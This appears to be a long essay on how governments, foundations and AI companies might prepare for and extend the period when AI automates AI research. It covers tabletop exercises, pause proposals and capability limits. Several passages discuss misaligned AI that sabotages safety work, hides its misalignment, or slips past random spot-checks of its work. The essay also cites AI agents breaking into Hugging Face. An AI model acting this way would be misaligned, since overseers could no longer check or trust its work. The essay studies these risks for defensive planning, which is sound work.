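In a tabletop exercise, small groups talk their way through a developing crisis under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) notes that these exercises are much simpler to run than technical ones on simulated computer networks, and also suit managers with less technical jobs.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organization RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

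In the opening round, the government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, though this meant admitting its own failure and acting against a company it had treated as a national asset. Then the organizers introduced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring one company no longer solved the problem.

The officials had no agreed threshold for when a run of AI incidents becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't judge the risk themselves and had to rely on what the developer told them. They didn't know which critical systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

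RAND's American exercise began with a more extreme event, a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four sessions described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played the National Security Council's top committee and advised the US president. They favoured very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to be effective. They wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

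A plan for such an attack therefore needs a section for the period when nobody knows who is responsible. It could list steps that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as disconnecting the most important systems, and hold back steps that would be disastrous if officials had blamed the wrong country.

An exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is set closer to the start of crunch time. Participants, including people from industry, universities and think tanks, received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They later saw signs of foreign interference and of a possible breakthrough to artificial general intelligence.

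Other groups have turned the race to build advanced AI into a game. The organizers of one game, who have run it 43 times over four years, say that races between players tend to destabilize the simulated world and that international cooperation is crucial for preventing catastrophe. But the results of these games can depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who played another game twice reported that humans won easily when a worried and competent US government led a pause, and that the AIs won easily when China was given that role. A player who tried a 90-minute game and one lasting more than six hours learned about as much from each. In both, the outcome depended on quick decisions by the person running the game, so a clever plan might have succeeded or failed for reasons that had little to do with the real world.

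AI companies hold exercises too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. This planning may protect the companies, but it won't teach their staff how to contain a dangerous model.

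Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for 30 years. People treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic and expect Washington to act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence of the threat. Lawson is right that rehearsing an event doesn't make it more likely, and planners shouldn't treat a vivid exercise as a forecast. But the gaps that Shamir and colleagues found would matter in any serious AI crisis, however likely their scenario is.

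### Whether exercises improve performance

RAND used its exercises to find gaps in policy and didn't test whether taking part helps officials handle a real crisis. Exercises are an established way to train people for disasters, public health emergencies and cyberattacks, but a team that does well in an exercise may still do badly in a real incident, especially one unlike anything it has practised.

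An organization with many teams could choose half of them at random to rehearse, then give all of them a new scenario without warning and measure how long they take to decide and how many serious mistakes they make. This would still be a simulation, but it would show whether practice helps with a problem the teams haven't seen.

There is also little guidance to rehearse from. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher's proposed framework combines a response that contains the system and neutralizes the threat with infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage. Among other measures, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and AI companies build stronger safety cultures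 and make systems secure from the design stage.

### Decisions to settle beforehand

Chris Leong, another reader of Tyre's essay, predicted the officials' main difficulty five years earlier. He asked who would declare crunch time, on what grounds, how far ahead, and whether there should be several levels. He thought that if people didn't discuss these questions in advance, they might spend far too much of the window arguing over whether it had begun.

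In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described how Coefficient Giving normally approves a grant. A fairly junior employee finds an opportunity and persuades a manager, who persuades someone higher up, through two, three or sometimes four layers. Nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour this way, and Cotra didn't know what should replace the process. It may also be too slow. If each of four layers took two weeks, approval would take eight weeks, about 15% of a 12-month window.

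Wiblin thought fear would cause further delay, because a donor might worry about spending $10 billion on what looked like an intelligence explosion and having nothing to show for it. Cotra added that AI might become excellent at mathematics and some kinds of safety research while remaining bad at grantmaking. The foundation's own work would then feel much the same, and its staff wouldn't feel that crunch time had come. She therefore wants the foundation and its grantees to keep testing which parts of their work AI can do.

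Releasing money in stages makes a mistake less costly. The table shows how a foundation with a $2 billion reserve might do it. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Who decides | Spending limit | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | Head of the AI programme | $5 million, for drills and trial purchases | After 6 months |
| One agreed start signal | Any two of three named people | $100 million | After 30 days |
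| Two independent signals, and useful results from the money already spent | A committee of the board, within 72 hours | $1 billion | Every month |

If the foundation finds at the 30-day review that the alarm was false, it will have spent at most $105 million, about 5% of the reserve. The remaining risk is that it releases the large sum too late. The rules should therefore set a default in case the committee misses its deadline, such as continuing to spend at the existing rate until the committee meets.

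Naming three people instead of two also makes it more likely that at least two will be available. If each is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, that chance rises from 81% to about 97%.

Agreed evidence needs regular revision. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July change clarified that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The company says in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A foundation that had tied the release of its own money to Anthropic's threshold would have had to decide each time whether to adopt the new wording.

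### What AI companies have written down

AI companies have settled more in advance than most foundations have, but mainly how they will decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff send test results to a Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for more evidence or recommend safeguards. The company's leaders make the final decision. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough, and they had to share their reasons with the board and an outside trust before going ahead.

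Both companies have also promised to hold drills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an earlier version, assigned one team to manage "safety drills" and called for a fast-track process for emergencies. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised exercises for several kinds of incident, including a pause in training, the theft of a model and a severe failure of safeguards in a released model. The list of governance measures in the July 2026 version no longer includes this promise, though Anthropic may still hold such exercises.

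OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan for detecting a problem, judging how serious it is, containing it, finding its cause and reporting it to the authorities. The section on incidents doesn't specify who may shut down a model or how quickly they must decide, which are the details a drill would test.

None of these procedures specifies when a company should move large amounts of AI labour from improving its models to making them safe. Cotra doubts that a large company can make such a change suddenly, even if it has planned to, and would rather it increase the share devoted to safety on a schedule as its models improve. A company that started at 1% and doubled the share every three months would reach 32% after 15 months, with five chances along the way to learn how to use the extra labour well.

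## Using the window and making it longer

Rules about who decides, and how quickly, don't settle what the AI should do once the window opens. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had roughly the same answer: as AI improves, the companies will use more of it to make later AI safe. Some plans were more explicit than others about expecting a particular period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Cotra wants society to use that period to move as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protecting people from it.

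### What the AI would work on

Alignment comes first, because people can rely on AI for other work only if it is honest and does what they ask. The first systems that can do much of the research would help align and control the next generation, which would help with the one after that.

Other AI labour would go to cyberdefence, finding and fixing weaknesses in power grids and weapons systems before attackers with similar AI could exploit them. In biodefence, AI could help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment faster. Cotra also hopes that AI can improve collective decisions, for example by searching the huge range of possible policies for ones that both sides of a dispute would accept. Wiblin added problems from a list by Forethought, such as stopping whoever controls the AI from seizing power, and agreeing how to share space resources before anyone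 races to grab them.

Cotra argues that asking AI to solve the problems that AI creates is less circular than it can sound, because people have often done the same with earlier technologies. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too, and computers help people catch hackers as well as hack. She admits that AI is a harder case, because people may have only a year or so to get the defences working.

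### Which abilities arrive first

Cotra's plan needs a window of at least six months or so, a timely start signal, and AI that becomes very useful for safety while people can still control it.

Even a long window helps little if AI has the wrong abilities. Cotra describes AI that is brilliant at, say, making the next model learn from fewer examples, but bad at everything else, including safety research. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be very troubling in itself, because it couldn't take over or invent weapons. Cotra compared these systems to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins superbly but has no broader awareness. She replied that the danger might come at the very end, because narrow systems might search almost blindly until they found a design for a general AI that then improved extremely fast. People would know for months that the window was open but have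 no AI that could help them.

The risk is real because companies work hardest on making AI good at coding and AI research, where feedback is quick. In late 2025, AI was much more useful to Cotra's friends in machine learning than to her, since she spent her time on grant decisions and what she called "weird thinking". But much of safety research looks like machine learning, and the friends getting large speedups were safety researchers. So she expects AI to help with alignment early, and worries more about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design.

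Slow feedback may also leave AI better at proposing plans than at carrying them out. A person can rate a proposal within an hour, but it takes a year to find out whether an AI can run a year-long project with thousands of people and robots.

AI will be good at improving AI by crunch time, so people could use some of that skill to partly make up for the missing abilities, for instance by building a model that excels at biodefence. If the model took three months to build in a 12-month window, people would have nine months left to use it.

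### Whether people can trust the work

Wiblin suggested that alignment is the worst job to give an AI that may be misaligned, and that other problems would be safer. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a biological weapon has a reason to do biodefence badly. It also has a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, because people who think clearly might notice that it is misaligned.

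Companies would begin without knowing whether their AI was aligned, so they would have to restrict what it could do, check its work, and study the inside of the model for signs of deception. Cotra argues that checking everything slows the work, but checking too little gives the AI the power to take over.

Suppose a person needs one hour to check work that would have taken ten hours to do. Each person can then approve at most ten times as much work as they could have done alone, however many AI researchers the company runs. If people check only one piece in 20, chosen at random, the limit rises to 200 times as much. But an AI that sabotages ten pieces has about a 60% chance of going undetected, even if the checkers catch all the sabotage in the pieces they check.

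Cotra is fairly optimistic that people could get useful work out of early systems that aren't far beyond human ability. If they couldn't, the AI might help only with building stronger AI and hold back on all protective work. She hopes companies would have to report this publicly and the news would lead to a slowdown. But people would then have to solve alignment without AI's help, which she calls a bad situation even with much more time.

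### How much labour companies would move

Cotra thinks the companies' plan would most likely fail for a simpler reason, which is that they never move much labour to safety. In her example, a company has the equivalent of 100,000 very capable human researchers and puts only 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety. That may be more safety labour than the company had before, but it is very little given how fast everything else is moving.

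Moving more would slow the company's progress towards stronger AI, though perhaps less than proportionally. Kokotajlo told the law and national security publication Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times as fast, and a tenth as much might make it a third as fast. The table applies this guess to a company that moves computing power to safety along with its AI researchers. If it moved neither, the company would reach superintelligence in 12 months.

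| Share moved to safety | AI researchers on safety | Safety research in 12 months | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 researcher-years | About 4 hours |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 researcher-years | About 19 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 researcher-years | About 4.7 months |

Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the safety labour by 100 and causes a delay of less than three weeks. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies it by only five and adds another four months of delay. If each doubling of safety research adds the same amount of progress, the first increase produces almost three times as much progress as the second (6.6 doublings compared with 2.3).

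On these figures, a company with the one-month lead Cotra expected could move 10% of its labour and stay just ahead even if its competitors didn't do the same, but it would lose that lead long before it finished a year at 50%. The calculation rests on one rough estimate, and a small delay could grow if it left the company with weaker AI researchers later. Even so, competition is a much better excuse for refusing to move 50% than for refusing to move 10%.

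Wiblin wrote in his summary of the interview that no company had committed to redirecting any particular fraction of its AI labour during crunch time. The OpenAI and Anthropic safety policies described earlier set conditions for training or releasing a model, not for allocating AI labour. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, but a company could sincerely believe this and still give safety 0.1% of its AI labour until the last moment. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much of the research was for safety.

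Cotra would like companies to report how much of their staff, internal AI use, and effort to adapt models to particular tasks goes to safety and how much goes to building stronger AI. She expects competition to keep the safety share small unless there are firmer commitments.

Companies could remove that pressure by all agreeing to spend, say, half of their computing power on safety, so that none fell behind the others. Cotra thinks such a contract would run into serious antitrust problems, although Wiblin suggested that governments could make an exception or coordinate it themselves. A law would have to define safety research, but some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Inspectors would have to ask team leaders what their teams were doing, and Cotra doubts that regulators have enough people who would understand the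 answers.

A cruder rule would be easier to enforce. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggests that governments could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. An inspector would only have to tell research from customer service. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is technically feasible, because limiting the connections between the chips in a data centre makes it very inefficient for training. But the rule would also restrict safety research, and a company could still spend nearly all of its 20% on stronger AI.

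### Whether alignment is too hard for a short window

Other people think the plan would fail even if the companies moved half their labour. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for nations to ban advanced AI worldwide. Wiblin pointed out that people who consider alignment extremely hard see little sense in asking AI to solve it, since they would assume anything the AI proposed was sabotage.

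Kokotajlo is less pessimistic, but in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, he says a few months probably aren't enough and a year probably isn't either. His main reason is that some failures stay hidden. A company can learn from an incident it sees, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. But a very capable misaligned AI might realize it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer has to, so people can't simply test for the problem and correct it.

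Kokotajlo also expects AI to go through several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, and people may need to stop and redo training each time. Four halts of three months each would add a year. Safety measures may also take time, so he doubts that anyone can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment even in a decade. A billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Overall, he expects that people won't solve it in time.

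Some people inside the companies share part of this worry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the Hugging Face break-in.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both want AI to do much of the alignment research, and Cotra also says that 12 months isn't enough time to get everything in order. They mainly disagree about which obstacle comes first. If Cotra is right, a firm commitment to move 10% of AI labour would greatly improve the odds. But if hidden failures are the main obstacle, the same commitment would produce a lot of research that nobody could safely rely on, and more time would help more than more labour.

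### Spending a lead early or late

*Slowing AI* points out that a leading company can use its lead to slow down only once. The post adds that a clear lead makes it easier for the leading labs to coordinate and may make them race less. People who want to slow AI now should therefore prefer measures that preserve the lead, such as slowing the spread of ideas to rivals, which mostly holds back those who are behind.

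In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that US companies led Chinese ones by about six months. If the US companies had all paused for three months that autumn, they would have had three months of lead left for the period when AI can do alignment research. With half of Cotra's 100,000 AI researchers working on safety, three months at that stage would provide 12,500 researcher-years. A pause today would mostly give human researchers three more months, which is a strong reason to save the lead for later.

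But a company that saves its lead may never use it to slow down. Someone could steal its models, as Christiano fears, or a rival could catch up on its own. The company's leaders could also decide to keep going once they were close to superintelligence. Saving a lead makes sense only for a company that has good security and has decided beforehand what would make it stop.

One reader of *Slowing AI* concluded that if time near the end is so valuable, researchers should look now for ways to keep crunch time stable for a very long time.

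### Stretching one year into ten

Similarly, Cotra would vote to make the transition take 10, 15 or 20 years if a clear warning showed that AI was about to go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability within 12 months. She sees slowing down as part of the plan to redirect AI labour rather than an alternative to it, because people need something useful to do with the extra time.

She also thinks of a pause as a matter of degree. By default, almost 100% of AI labour goes into making AI stronger, and in a complete stop 0% does. People could choose any share in between and change it repeatedly. For example, they might let AI get somewhat stronger at biodefence if it remained easy to control.

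However, moving labour adds little time unless a company moves nearly all of it. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that a company that moves half its computing power away from building stronger AI would stretch a 12-month transition to less than 17 months. To stretch it to ten years, research would have to go ten times slower, so the company would need to move about 99%. That share would have to keep rising, because the world's supply of chips keeps growing. A ten-year transition therefore requires a limit on how strong AI may become or on how much computing power anyone may use to improve it, not just generous funding for safety research.

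The growing supply of chips is also why Cotra doesn't want the world to pause for ten years and then restart. She would rather advance gradually, because a long pause could end in a sudden jump. Kokotajlo guesses that research would go about ten times as fast with 100 times as much computing power. If computing power grew that much during a pause, a transition that would have taken 12 months before the pause would take about five weeks after it.

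### Bostrom's case for a short pause at the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom reaches a different conclusion by asking what would be best for people alive today. Around 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so each year of delay means more deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation.

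His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it goes well. On those assumptions, launching it now raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This only compares launching now with never launching, and the more useful question is how long to wait while AI becomes safer.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next 12 months, at 5% a year for five years, and then at 2% a year. The best length for a pause depends on how high the risk is to begin with:

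| Risk of catastrophe when AGI first exists | Best pause before launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

A rough calculation shows where these figures come from. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 35% after 3.6 months and to about 26% a year later. Waiting one more year would lower it by only 1.3 percentage points. During that year about 2.5% of people would die of other causes, and a launch would have had a 74% chance of saving them, so waiting loses about 1.9 points. The pause should therefore end. If the risk starts at 80%, it is still about 42% at that stage. Another year then gains 2.1 points and loses only 1.5, and waiting remains worthwhile until progress slows again.

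In Bostrom's model, it is often better to reach AGI sooner because safety research goes faster once AGI exists. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if AGI is five years away and the current risk is 20%, the best choice would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The result depends heavily on his deliberate choice to leave out future generations. Someone who included them would accept a much longer delay to reduce extinction risk by a few percentage points. The result also depends on how quickly safety research reaches diminishing returns. In a simpler version of the model, where risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady 10% each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, close to the decade that Cotra wants. Danger from other sources would shorten the best delay. In the 20% case, it would fall from 1.3 years to about 6.6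 months if the death rate doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because of war or engineered diseases.

Moving fast first and slowing down later also has a practical difficulty. In the model, whoever reaches AGI can choose to pause. Companies that have raced each other to that point may be unable to, and they would then have reached the danger sooner without the benefit of a pause. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

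### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal for a long slowdown. It is a scenario of what the group thinks should happen, unlike its earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the new scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

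In the scenario, US presidential candidates debate five options, which the group orders roughly by speed:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Does the same and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can check |
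| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how Plan A would work. The two governments would take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies can design or make them. They would then track down existing chips, and the group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of them. All the new and recovered chips would go into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Research there would be public, though customers' conversations with AI would stay private. The governments would set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together.

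In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. Millions or billions of these systems would then work on alignment, under guard and monitored by other AI in case they weren't trustworthy. In the essay's scenario, they would do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. Even ten billion would be 200,000 times what half of Cotra's 100,000 AI researchers could do in a year. Plan A is thus a version of the companies' own plan with much more time and labour, and with governments stopping anyone from racing ahead.

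The slowdown can't last forever. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, according to the essay. China or the United States might use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build a secret superintelligence, which the group thinks would take a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous AI might eventually need only the kind of computers a university owns.

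If the deal collapsed, the world would have far more chips than when the deal began, and the race would go faster than before. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the extra chips "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project therefore wants both countries to be able to destroy all the data centres built since the agreement, which would return them roughly to where they began.

Publishing all research would let outsiders see how companies train AI and would spread power among more countries, but it would also give the best algorithms to anyone with hidden chips. The group replies that a secret project couldn't keep up with the public ones. That reply is least reassuring during the pause, when the public projects aren't advancing.

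Timing is a bigger problem. The decision to pursue Plan A falls in 2028 or 2029, after the election, and the equipment for checking data centres would take one or two years to develop. Several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, the agreement would come too late unless governments and engineers started work almost immediately. Kokotajlo has already changed part of the plan, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow them too.

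The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse. One reader of the group's announcement thought it had missed a likelier political outcome, that a president might take over the AI companies if AI dominates the 2028 election and voters dislike them.

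### Limits on how strong AI may become

Plan A depends on governments, but support for some kind of slowdown grew inside the AI companies during 2026. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government in a statement to help build the tools for pacing AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the statement, which he found very encouraging.

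OpenAI proposed its own limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. Altman and Brockman write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

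A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki had suggested perplexity a few days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. In the passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki says that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors but that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. A commenter from METR thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

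Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes them in detail.

The most basic problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

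Companies could also easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

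Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what people fear about crunch time, but the hardest to measure. METR's estimates of this speedup for Anthropic varied so widely with the method that two companies could report very different figures for the same rate of progress.

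Limits of this kind could help with the failure Cotra considers most likely. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A company that wanted stronger AI would then have to put labour into safety first. But it would also have an incentive to choose easy milestones or train its models to pass the tests, so outsiders would need to set the milestones and check the results.

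Limits that only American companies accept could extend the window only briefly. If Chinese companies are six months behind and don't accept the limits, they would catch up in about six months, or sooner if they kept learning from American research. A longer delay would need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides were keeping to it.
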